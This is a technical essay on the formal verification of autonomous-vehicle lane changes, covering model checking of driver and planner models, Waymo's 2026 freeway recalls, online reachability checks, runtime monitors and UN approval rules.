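A model checker cannot search the continuous driver model directly. In *To Err is Human*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Eiras (2018) estimates that dividing it into a fine grid would take nearly 7 billion states for the steering and speed module alone. He instead simulated lane changes in advance and stored their outcomes in tables, so each lane change is a single transition. Unlike the two-car model, the simulation checks for collisions during the manoeuvre. The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which every transition has a fixed probability.

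Salvucci's driver changes lane when the time gap to the car ahead falls below a threshold. Eiras replaced this rule with probabilities and defined three driver types. His formulas give the following chances for each decision, before he adds errors in judging distance:

| Driver | Pulls out when 2 s behind the slower car | Moves back when 10 m ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 14% | 82% |
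| Average | 30% | 48% |
| Cautious | 45% | 16% |

The aggressive driver thus tends to come close before pulling out and to cut in soon after passing.

The assistance system can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down. It can also adjust the acceleration by up to 1 m/s² and choose one of three ways to steer. Adding these options turns the Markov chain into a Markov decision process, and the model checker PRISM finds the choices that minimise the probability of a crash. The example models in the thesis had between 6 and 487 states for the human alone. In ten random scenarios, the models with assistance had between 12,213 and 448,145 states. Building the models took about 4 s on average without assistance and almost 5 minutes with it.

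In the paper's main example, the driver travels at 25 m/s and starts 50 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. The probability of a crash is 48.9% without assistance and 24.2% with it. Both rates are unrealistically high. A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² needs only 25 m to match the slower car's speed, and motorways could not operate if half of such encounters ended in a crash. Because the modelled driver crashes far too often, halving the crash rate is weak evidence that the system would help real people.

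Eiras compared several versions of the system. The table gives approximate minimum crash probabilities for a driver at 30 m/s who starts 50 m behind a car doing 22 m/s:

| Assistance | Aggressive | Average | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions, which the driver always follows | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suggestions, which the driver follows 10% of the time | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| The same, plus control of acceleration | 21% | 8% | 3–4% |
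| The same, plus control of steering | 14% | 5% | 2% |

On a slightly shorter road, the aggressive driver's crash probability without assistance was 39%. A saboteur in control of the system could raise it to 53%.

Progress also improved in the same scenario. An aggressive driver's chance of finishing the 500 m in under 19 s without a crash rose from about 69% with suggestions alone to about 86% with all three kinds of assistance. Over 100 random scenarios, Eiras and colleagues found that assistance raised the typical chance of finishing safely within 21 s. The thesis, which considered only the runs that reached the end, found no clear improvement in the median for a 22 s limit and a possible decline for cautious drivers, but its figure for the assisted driver is only a lower bound. Eiras also warns that the assisted driver may not achieve both the lowest crash probability and the best progress,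 because they may require different strategies.

Only part of this model is based on observations of people. Salvucci had corrected and validated his steering and speed rules with real driving data. Eiras assumed the lane-change probabilities, the three driver types and the willingness to follow suggestions, and he used no real-world data of his own. Some entries in his tables are averages over 100 simulated trials, which adds further uncertainty. A crash probability near 50% estimated this way has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. PRISM's calculations are exact for the resulting model, but the last digit of 48.9% has no practical meaning.

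In the model, the driver's response to each suggestion is also independent of earlier responses. If the chance of following each suggestion is 10%, the driver follows at least one of ten with a probability of 65%. A real driver who distrusts the system may follow none of them.

In the two-car model, the risk depends heavily on whether each driver's behaviour varies from step to step or drivers differ consistently from one another. Suppose A drives fast and hopes that B stays slow. If every driver has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching A's speed at each step, the chance that the cars are still abreast after ten steps is one in ten billion. If instead one driver in ten always matches A, the chance is one in ten, however long A waits. In both cases, drivers match A equally often in the first step, so data on single moments cannot distinguish them.

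### What recordings of real drivers can settle

A verdict that relies on human behaviour requires data on how often drivers let others in, close the gap or change lane without signalling. The first two can decide whether a lane change succeeds. Suppose A begins a lane change of average duration, 5.7 s, in front of B at the same speed. If B accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout, the gap shrinks by 32 m, and if B slows at 1 m/s², it grows by 16 m. Half of the lane-changing cars in the highD data were within 35 m of the vehicle ahead, so B could close nearly all of a typical gap by accelerating.

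Researchers can use recorded paths, such as those in highD, to measure how drivers respond when another vehicle moves in front of them. The paths do not include indicator signals, so they cannot show how often drivers fail to signal. The recordings also show ordinary traffic, so they are poor evidence of how people behave around cars they recognise as automated.

Li and colleagues cite experiments in which an automated car's actions influenced what human drivers did. This is a problem for any fitted model, because the drivers' behaviour depends partly on the strategy that engineers want to verify. For example, if A always drops back when B speeds up, drivers may learn to speed up. Engineers would then have to collect new data after changing A's strategy.

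Rare behaviour is harder still to measure. Even if none of the 7,674 car lane changes that Li, Li and Ni studied in highD had involved a driver steering into a car alongside, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as one in 2,600. A proof that relies on the duty assumption would need a far lower rate, which no dataset of that size can establish.

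## More cars and real planning software

The fifth premise of the transfer argument is that a car's software implements the verified strategy. In the two-car model, A's strategy consists of three rules and a coin toss. The code for a real lane change can exceed a thousand lines and must handle several other cars at once.

### How the number of states grows

Each car added to the two-car model brings its own lane, its own speed and A's lead over it. These have 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 combinations, so every extra car multiplies the number of states by 28. It also multiplies the combinations of moves by 4:

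| Cars | States | Combinations of moves | States × moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 16 | 1,792 |
| 3 | 3,136 | 64 | 200,704 |
| 5 | about 2.5 million | 1,024 | about 2.5 billion |
| 11 | about 1.2 × 10^15 | about 4.2 million | about 5 × 10^21 |

At a billion combinations per second, a computer would finish the five-car model in 2.5 seconds and the eleven-car model in about 160,000 years.

The larger model is also less complete. It stores only A's lead over each car, and a lead of 3 stands for three cells or more. If two cars are both far behind A, their stored leads are the same whether they are side by side or 100 m apart. The model can therefore detect A's collisions but not every collision between the other cars.

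### Searching without listing the states

A symbolic model checker describes sets of states with formulas. For example, "A is fast and ahead of every other car" covers 24 states in the two-car model and about 120 billion states with eleven cars, but the formula needs only one more condition for each added car.

Such a formula can also support a proof that examines only one step. As with two cars, a fast car that is ahead stays ahead, so if A starts in one of these states and always drives fast, it never touches another car. An unbounded check automatically searches for a formula of this kind, which must cover the starting states, stay true after every step and exclude all collisions. The search can take seconds or weeks, and engineers can't predict how long.

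A bounded check considers only runs of a fixed length k. If I describes the starting states, T the allowed steps and P the safety property, the checker asks a solver for states s₀ to s_k that satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬P(s_k)

Any solution to the formula is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the checker adds a step and tries again. An extra car adds a few variables per step, but solving the formula can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

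If the property holds, a bounded check never finishes, because it finds no violation at any depth and keeps searching deeper. In the first section's example of two cars that stay in their lanes, the search reached all 26 states within four steps, so an engineer could safely stop a bounded check at that depth. For a large model, nobody knows the equivalent depth beforehand.

### Runs on a grid

Engineers can also shrink the search by specifying how cars move. Tulcan and colleagues do this in Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic, the grid-based logic mentioned in the first section. The road is a grid of cells, and the operators Front, Back, Left and Right refer to the neighbouring cells. Each vehicle's position has a name, such as SV for the car under study and POV for another car. The safety property is

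□ @_SV ¬POV

or: at all times, POV is not in SV's cell. Another operator, ↓, stores a position under a new name, so a formula can compare where a car is with where it was one step earlier. In this way, a user can write a motion assumption such as "POV either stays in its cell or moves one cell forward".

The algorithms list runs instead of states. With two cars on a road two lanes wide and four cells long, there are 8 × 8 = 64 arrangements and 64^5, or about 1.1 billion, sequences of five arrangements. The number of runs grows much faster than the number of states. In the two-car model, there are about a trillion ways to choose moves for ten steps, but they all pass through the same 112 states.

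Tulcan and colleagues compared three algorithms with a limit of ten minutes per test. The last column shows the longest overtaking test that each one finished on the road with eight cells:

| Algorithm | Runs it generates | Longest test finished |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Every sequence of arrangements | 3 moments, 11.1 s |
| Optimised | Only sequences in which every arrangement meets given conditions, such as no two cars sharing a cell | 4 moments, 46.8 s |
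| Motion | Runs built moment by moment, using only moves that the motion assumptions allow | 5 moments, 48.2 s |

If a car can only stay or move one cell forward, it has two possible next cells instead of eight, which makes the search four times smaller at every step and 256 times smaller over four steps. Only the motion algorithm finished the tests in which a car joins a platoon. Its running time roughly quadrupled with each extra vehicle, from 1.75 s for a platoon of two to 101 s for five.

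Motion assumptions do not always reduce the number of runs to check. In one test, a road hazard may be present or absent in each of four cells, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 2^4 = 16. All three algorithms had to check the same 16.8 million runs of up to three moments.

The overtaking test measures the algorithms' speed but does not verify overtaking. In the published test code, the overtaking car moves one cell forward as it swerves out, two cells in each of two fast steps and one cell as it returns, for a total of six cells on a road that has four. The formula accepts runs that end early, so the algorithms checked only the beginning of the manoeuvre. A complete manoeuvre needs a road at least seven cells long, which would give the baseline algorithm about 270 times as many runs of five moments.

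### Lane-change code at Volvo Cars and Zenuity

Real software has many states even without traffic. Zita, Mohajerani and Fabian (2017), in *Application of formal verification to the lane change module*, studied the lane-change module of an autonomous vehicle at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019), in *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined a module at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of driving software. They report that an earlier check, apparently the 2017 one, had found a serious fault. In some circumstances, the car could signal right and check for traffic on the right, then move left.

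The Zenuity module keeps track of the stages of a lane change. In every cycle it receives a request to go left, go right or stay, and it passes commands to the software that plans the path. The team checked that the car always moves to the side it has indicated. They translated the MATLAB code by hand for three tools:

| Tool | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | Searches a state machine that represents the code | Found a violation in under a second, with a counterexample 43 events long |
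| TLA+ | Searches a description of the code in logical formulas | Found a violation, with a counterexample 5 steps long |
| SPARK | Tries to prove that each procedure in a rewritten program meets a contract | Could not prove the requirement |

The counterexamples differ in length because one TLA+ step covers a whole function call, while a Supremica event covers much less. SPARK's result was ambiguous because a proof can fail when the code is wrong or when the contracts are too weak.

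The Supremica model included no other cars, yet it had 1,522,117 reachable states, more than the two-car model would have if extended to four cars. These states came from the module's 20 variables and internal modes.

The controller that Olderog and colleagues derived decides whether a lane change is safe partly by checking whether a car two lanes away is indicating. If that car signals one way and moves the other, the check is unreliable, which would undermine proofs about traffic. A model without indicators could not reveal this fault.

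Selvaraj and colleagues found that it took extra effort to get the level of detail right when translating the code into a model by hand. Engineers also have to keep the model consistent with the code, which is difficult when the code changes every week.

### Translating a planner automatically

In 2024, König, Heinzemann and colleagues automated the translation in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*. They worked on a planner that Bosch was developing with Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, for automated motorway driving. The planner chooses manoeuvres, and other software turns them into a path. They checked the more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decide when to move towards the faster lane.

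Their process has four stages:

1. A parser reads the C++ code. Comments in the code link the planner's variables to those of a traffic model, for example by stating that the planner's `agent.v` is the traffic model's `ego.v`.
2. The tools translate the planner's logic into a small verification language and from there into the input language of the model checker nuXmv.
3. nuXmv searches the planner and the traffic model together. The traffic model tells the planner where the other cars are, the planner chooses a manoeuvre, and the traffic model works out the next situation.
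4. If nuXmv finds a counterexample, the tools draw the traffic scene and write a scenario that a simulator can replay.

Developers with no model-checking experience could usually update the comments themselves. The traffic model needs substantial work only if the planner starts using information that is not in the model.

The modelled road has three straight lanes, and time advances in steps of one second. In each step, every other car picks a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s². With ten other cars, that makes 15^10, or about 580 billion, combinations per step, without counting lane changes. A car that changes lane first signals, then occupies both lanes while it crosses. Both stages vary in length, and the car may abort during either one.

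The model assumes perfect sensing and control. It also assumes that the other cars, however aggressively they drive, always leave the planner's car able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s².

König and colleagues checked whether the planner's car could run into a car in front of it, and found two ways it could.

### The hidden braking car

The planner stores the road as up to three gaps, one in its own lane and one in each neighbouring lane. For each gap it records only the nearest car in front and the nearest car behind. Cars further ahead do not affect its decisions, even if the sensors detect them.

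In the counterexample, the planner's car follows a leader, and a second car is ahead of the leader. The second car brakes hard. In the last step it goes from 8 m/s to a standstill, while the leader moves out of the lane and accelerates from 13 to 19 m/s. The planner responds only to its leader, which is pulling away, so its car speeds up from 9 to 11 m/s and hits the stopped car.

Tracking two cars ahead would not solve the problem, because however many cars a planner tracks, they can all leave the lane together and reveal a stationary car. The planner has to keep enough distance to stop in the worst case, which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not require.

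### The double merge

The planner also checks only one lane to each side. In the second counterexample, it decides to move into the middle lane, switches on the indicator, and waits two steps before moving. The middle lane looks free throughout, but another car is crossing into it from the far side, and the two cars collide as the other car arrives.

The two-car model has only two lanes, so it cannot contain this fault. However, Hilscher and colleagues designed their lane-change protocol to exclude this conflict by having a car withdraw if its claim overlaps another car's. König and colleagues suggest similar repairs, in which the planner could cancel lane changes more flexibly or its gaps could include cars that are between the neighbouring lane and the one beyond.

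They accept that the other driver might also have avoided the crash. The run is also extreme, because the planner's car starts from a standstill and the car it meets brakes from 35 to 4 m/s within four seconds.

### Running times

The team wanted checks to take about two minutes when a developer proposes a change and about four hours overnight. Before a release, five days or more might be acceptable. The average times were:

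| Other cars | Bounded check | Unbounded check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute at most | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute at most | about 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes at most | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes at most | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 minutes at most | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

Bounded checks with up to four other cars are fast enough to run on every proposed change, and checks with ten can run overnight.

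The unbounded times make the checks look faster than they were, because they include only the runs that finished, two with three cars and one with four. Others, especially with earlier versions of the traffic model, ran for days or weeks until the team stopped them. The planner also contained a fault in all the timed runs, so even the unbounded checks ended with a counterexample, and their times do not show how long it would take to prove that a correct planner is safe. Small changes to the planner or the traffic model could also double or triple the running time.

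Checks with more than two other cars revealed no new faults. This fits the two counterexamples, since the hidden braking car scenario needs only two other cars and the double merge only one. But it is weak evidence that two are always enough. nuXmv returns essentially the same counterexample until someone fixes the fault, so adding cars was unlikely to reveal a different fault. König and colleagues found both faults in the same version of the planner only because they prevented it from changing lanes in one of the checks. The number of cars needed also depends on the planner. If it tracked two cars ahead in each lane, the hidden braking car scenario would need a third other car.

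### Why faults transfer better than proofs

A proof about a model carries over to the road only if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen in the real system. Such a model may also include crashes that could never happen. König and colleagues conclude that no simplified model can have both proofs and counterexamples that always hold for the real system.

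Widening the model's acceleration limits makes its proofs of safety more reliable and its counterexamples less reliable, and narrowing them does the opposite. If a real car can brake at 9 m/s², which is harder than the model allows, the model leaves out some real crashes, and a proof may not hold for real traffic. If few real cars can gain 6 m/s in a second at motorway speed, the model includes crashes that are nearly impossible, and a counterexample may be spurious.

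Engineers can check a counterexample, however, because it is a single run. König and colleagues ran the full driving software in simulation on every counterexample they present, and the crashes occurred there too. The crashes were therefore not caused by a translation error or the one-second steps. The simulations do not show how often such traffic occurs.

A proof covers all runs, so there is no single run to replay. König and colleagues therefore designed the traffic model to include too many crashes rather than too few, but they have not examined how well it does this. Some of its assumptions tend to leave crashes out. Perfect sensing removes any crash that a sensor error would cause. The one-second step could also hide collisions. Two 5 m cars in the same lane overlap for only 10 m of relative movement, so if one closes on the other at more than 10 m/s, it can pass through the other between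 two checks unless the model rules this out separately.

The team could not publish the industrial planner, so they wrote a replacement of about 100 lines that contains both faults. After they repaired it, nuXmv proved that it never causes a crash in the model. König and colleagues say it is unclear what such a proof means for the real system.

### Planners that use neural networks

The translated planner consists of explicit rules without loops or recursion. König and colleagues could in principle translate a neural network written in C++ the same way, but they consider this infeasible at present because of running time and numerical instability.

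Researchers can still use a model checker to generate tests for a neural planner. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, did this in 2025, and Griggio and Tonetta had also worked on the Bosch study. They extended the 2023 method from the first section, in which a model checker produces 144 traffic scenarios for the simulator CARLA. This time they tested four publicly available neural driving systems. Each drove every scenario in four kinds of weather and from three starting arrangements, which makes 1,728 runs per system:

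| System | Runs in which it hit a car in front | Runs in which it missed its destination | Runs that followed the planned scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 |

TCP had by far the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in a neighbouring lane. But it failed to reach its destination in 59% of runs, so ranking the systems by safety alone would have put the least useful one first.

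The model represents the neural system with a simple stand-in that holds a steady speed and brakes hard if it would otherwise hit the car in front. Errors in the stand-in can't produce a false verdict, because a monitor checks each simulated run directly. They can, however, cause runs to depart from the planned scenario. In the 2023 tests, fewer than half of Interfuser's runs followed it, and 172 of its 253 crashes happened in runs that did not. Those still count as crashes, but the model did not predict them.

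Some crashes also reflect the simulated traffic more than the system under test. The other cars follow a fixed script and do not react, so they may cut in where a human driver would wait. In one scenario, a car moved into Interfuser's lane at close range in heavy rain at night. Interfuser kept accelerating after the car entered its lane and braked only after the collision. The same scenario did not end in a crash in the other three weather conditions.

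All four systems also drive at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h), far below motorway speeds. The tests can reveal faults in a neural planner, but unlike the check of the C++ code, they do not cover every run that the traffic model allows.

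## Motorway events outside the model and checks made while driving

In the two-car model, both lanes are always open and the only other road user is a car. Real motorways also have roadworks, emergency vehicles and police officers who direct traffic by hand. A proof about the model covers none of these. In November 2026, a large fleet of driverless cars had to stop using the motorway because of them.

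### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In six events in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported these events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

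Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

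The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and the rest followed quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| 6 November | A car in San Francisco tries to get around Highway Patrol cars that are holding back traffic; Waymo updates its software to reduce the risk from closed lanes |
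| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides in every city |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had kept entering construction zones after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May events (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo said that the recent construction-zone events involved no injuries or collisions (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo has continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

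The entries on 9 November matter most because they came three days after an update meant to reduce such entries (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, Waymo still had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim measure (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

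The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. An officer's order to stop still applies while the officer is out of view, so the car's strategy needs memory.

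Engineers could easily add a closed lane to the two-car model by using one extra bit to record whether the right lane is closed, which raises the number of states from 112 to 224. Without that bit, the coin-tossing strategy leads A into the right lane even when roadworks have closed it. A closed lane is also usually empty, so a planner that checks only for other cars would treat it as a very good gap.

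The extra bit helps only if A knows its value. Waymo's engineers had already changed the software because of closures, but its cars still drove into them. Modellers never add a bit for some other events because they don't think of them in time.

### Crash rates over 270 million miles

Waymo, by contrast, reports 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, based on more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

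A crash rate estimates how often cars crashed on the roads they actually drove, and it includes the effects of sensor errors, software faults and drivers who break the rules. It is weak evidence about events too rare to have occurred yet. A model proof covers rare events as well as common ones, but only those that the model contains. Neither method captured the closed-lane incidents, because they caused no crash and could not occur in a model where every lane is open.

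Motorways need separate figures, and the published comparison does not provide them. The detailed tables from Waymo, which cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, break down the results by city and by type of crash, but not by type of road. The human benchmark covers surface streets and excludes freeways. The types of crash show why the distinction matters:

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
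|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | 81% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 139 | 73 | 48% |

The first three rows account for 449 of the 707 injury crashes that Waymo avoided in this period, nearly two thirds. These types of crash are rare on motorways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier analysis of 56.7 million Waymo miles also found the largest reduction in intersection crashes. The crash types in the last two rows are more typical of motorways, and the reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller. The rear-end row counts crashes regardless of fault, so it includes those in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

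Separate motorway figures would take a long time to collect. If human drivers had one serious crash in every 10 million motorway miles, Waymo's cars would need about 30 million motorway miles without one before the company could say with 95% confidence that they crash less often. The software also changes in the meantime, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. A proof also applies to only one version of the software, but engineers can rerun a model checker overnight, which is much faster than driving 270 million miles again.

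### Checking each situation as it arises

Online verification lets a car check the traffic situation it is in, so engineers do not have to list every situation in advance. Althoff and Dolan (2014) proposed it in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* because every traffic situation is unique. Their method computes all the positions that the automated car and the other road users might occupy, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and accepts a plan only if the two sets never overlap. They demonstrated it on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

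The positions that a road user could occupy at a given moment form its reachable set. Later versions of the method add a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is a way out that the car keeps ready in case its next check fails. The car repeats the following cycle several times a second:

1. It measures where the other road users are and how fast they are moving.
2. It computes their reachable sets for the next few seconds under stated rules, such as a limit on braking.
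3. It takes the next short piece of the plan and checks that it avoids all these sets.
4. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts where this piece ends and leads to a safe state, such as standing still, and checks that too.
5. If both checks succeed, it drives the piece and stores the manoeuvre. Otherwise, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it stored in the previous cycle.

Suppose car A is driving at 30 m/s and is about to move into the right lane behind car B, which is driving at 25 m/s. The lane behind B is empty. Both cars can brake at up to 8 m/s². For simplicity, A checks the gap once a second and is treated as already in the right lane. In the worst case, B brakes at once and stops after 39 m, while A drives 30 m in the next second and then needs 56 m to stop. The check succeeds if the gap is more than 30 + 56 − 39 = 47 m.

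| Time | Gap, if B holds its speed | Result for one more second at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | accepted |
| 1 s | 55 m | accepted |
| 2 s | 50 m | accepted |
| 3 s | 45 m | rejected |

After 3 s, A is not allowed to continue at the same speed. It can still brake to a halt behind B, because the check at 2 s covered this manoeuvre starting at this moment, but it rarely has to. A proposal to brake gently at 2 m/s² for the next second passes the check, since A then needs 29 + 49 = 78 m to stop and has 45 + 39 = 84 m.

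The safety argument is by induction, like Hilscher and colleagues' proof about reserved spaces. A starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre, and in each cycle it either finds a new one or carries out the old one. The manoeuvre has to end in a state where A can stay safely, so A never needs to look beyond that state.

Checking in short pieces makes the method practical, because reachable sets grow quickly. If B can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², the range of its possible positions is 5 m long after one second, 20 m after two, 45 m after three and 111 m after five. A lane change takes 5.7 s on average, and a car that had to verify all of it in advance would seldom find enough room.

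Without rules, the sets would be larger still, because B could also swerve into any lane it can physically reach. Online verification therefore also relies on duty assumptions, but it applies them to the cars actually present and can withdraw them. *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich (Koschi and Althoff, 2017), stops applying a rule to any road user who breaks it. For example, if a driver exceeds the assumed top speed, the tool computes a larger reachable set for that car from then on.

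This kind of check would also address the two faults that model checking found in the Bosch planner, if the sensors detect the cars involved. The car hidden behind the leader can brake to a standstill, so its reachable set includes the stopping point even though the planner ignores that car. In the double merge, the car two lanes away may lawfully move into the middle lane, so its reachable set includes part of that lane. A can then change lane only if it has a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids that set.

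### From lane changes to decisions by a language model

The Munich group applied the idea to lane changes early. In *Verifying the Safety of Lane Change Maneuvers of Self-driving Vehicles Based on Formalized Traffic Rules*, Pek, Zahn and Althoff (2017) translated rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into conditions that a program can check. The check accepts a lane change only if the automated car would not be responsible for a collision that followed. They also proposed manoeuvres to avoid a collision, or make it less severe, when another driver misbehaves during the lane change. They tested the method on recorded American motorway traffic and simulated lane changes.

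Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) extended this to city traffic in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. The verification layer is separate from the planner, so it works with any planner. It either approves the planner's proposed trajectory or replaces it with a fail-safe one.

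They tested the layer on critical situations recorded in real city traffic, including a left turn at an intersection and jaywalking pedestrians. In one test they deliberately used a planner that did not account for other road users. The layer blocked every dangerous proposal, so the car still drove only safe trajectories. This is good evidence that the layer works without help from the planner. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader suggestion that the technique could drastically reduce accidents, because the test covered only a few situations and recorded road users do not react to what the automated car does. The situations were also urban, where a fail-safe manoeuvre can end with the car standing still. A car that stops in a motorway lane may meet its legal duties and still be hit from behind.

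Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) replace the planner with a large language model in *SanDRA*. Language models can reason about unusual scenes, but they sometimes produce false information and do not inherently account for how a car moves. SanDRA gives the model a description of the traffic and asks for a ranked list of driving actions. It translates each action into a temporal logic formula that includes traffic rules, then uses reachability analysis to discard unsafe actions.

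In the two-car model, suppose A is beside B and the language model ranks "change lane" first and "slower" second. Every way of changing lane leads into space that B may occupy, so the reachability check discards that action and A slows down instead. The language model's ranking affects how well A drives, but safety depends on the reachability check.

Lin and colleagues tested both unmodified and specially trained language models. Some tests compared the models' decisions with recorded traffic, and others had a simulated car carry them out, so that each decision affected the situations that followed. They report that the chosen actions were provably safe even in dense traffic, but they claim compliance with the traffic rules only "where possible". The check does not ensure progress either, so a language model that always chooses to stay behind a lorry will pass every time.

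A reachability check alone would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closed lanes. The reachable sets describe only road users, so a plan to enter an empty coned-off lane passes the check. The check can rule out that lane only if the car first recognises the cones, or the officers holding back the traffic, and marks the area as forbidden.

### Monitors and alarms

Other programs watch for moments when reality departs from the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such runtime monitors from a model whose safety has already been proved in KeYmaera, the theorem prover that Loos and colleagues used for cruise control. It produces three kinds of monitor:

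- A model monitor compares the last two measured states and raises an alarm if the model has no step from one to the other.
- A controller monitor checks each command before the car carries it out, and blocks commands that the proved controller could not have given.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the command would still be safe over the next cycle if the car's motion deviated from the model by a limited amount.

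ModelPlex derives the conditions by proof, so an engineer doesn't have to guess which deviations matter. In the two-car model, for example, a model monitor would raise an alarm if B braked so hard that A's lead changed by two cells in one step.

An alarm is useful only if a safe move remains. In the example with a safe distance of 78 m, the follower assumed that the car ahead would brake at no more than 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s², it stops after 35 m instead of 39 m, which leaves the follower about 4 m too little room to stop. If the monitor detects this during the one-second response time, the follower can avoid the collision by braking at 4.2 m/s² instead of the planned 4 m/s². Most cars can do this easily on a dry road. On a wet patch where the tyres deliver only 3 m/s², the follower cannot avoid the collision even if the monitor detects the problem.

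The duty assumption is harder to monitor. If B is abreast of A and begins to steer into A's lane, an alarm triggered when B touches the lane marking would come too late. In a smooth lane change lasting three seconds, B reaches the marking after about 1.1 s, but A has to start braking within 0.4 s to avoid a collision. Even if the lane change takes the average 5.7 s, B reaches the marking after about 2.1 s and A has to brake within 1.7 s. The monitor would have to respond to a small sideways movement well before B reaches the marking, but drivers often drift a little within their lane.

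A monitor that raises alarms earlier also raises more false ones. If it checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. On a busy motorway, each unnecessary braking is a small hazard for the traffic behind.

Waymo's June update worked partly like a runtime monitor. It slowed the car when the software detected a possible construction zone, and it let remote staff help more once a car had entered one. Both measures depend on detecting the closure, and the extra help comes only after the car has no clearly safe option. Stopping inside the zone may block works vehicles, and leaving means crossing the cones into moving traffic.

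### What approval rules ask for

Some approval rules already contain small traffic models. UN Regulation 79, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers systems that steer the car through a lane change at the driver's request. The car must not begin the manoeuvre if a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane is closer than

S = (v_r − v_A) · 0.4 s + (v_r − v_A)² / (2 · 3 m/s²) + v_A · 1 s

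where v_r is the speed of the approaching vehicle and v_A the speed of the car changing lane. The formula assumes that the driver behind starts to brake 0.4 s after the lane change begins, brakes at 3 m/s², and ends up one second behind. If A drives at 25 m/s and the vehicle behind at 130 km/h, S is 50 m. If both drive at 25 m/s, it is 25 m, about a third of the 78 m in the example from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The difference arises mainly because the UN formula assumes that A does not brake once it has moved over.

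UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways, has a similar rule for vehicles that cut in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle intrudes into the lane, exceeds

v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. For a difference of 5 m/s, this is 0.77 s, or a gap of less than 4 m. The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. These conditions are duty assumptions written into law.

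A model proof suits such rules well because it can cover every combination of speed and distance, while a test drive tries only a few. But Regulation 157 also requires track and road tests and an audit of how the maker analysed and managed the risks. A maker can include a proof in its safety documentation as supporting evidence, but the proof does not replace the tests.

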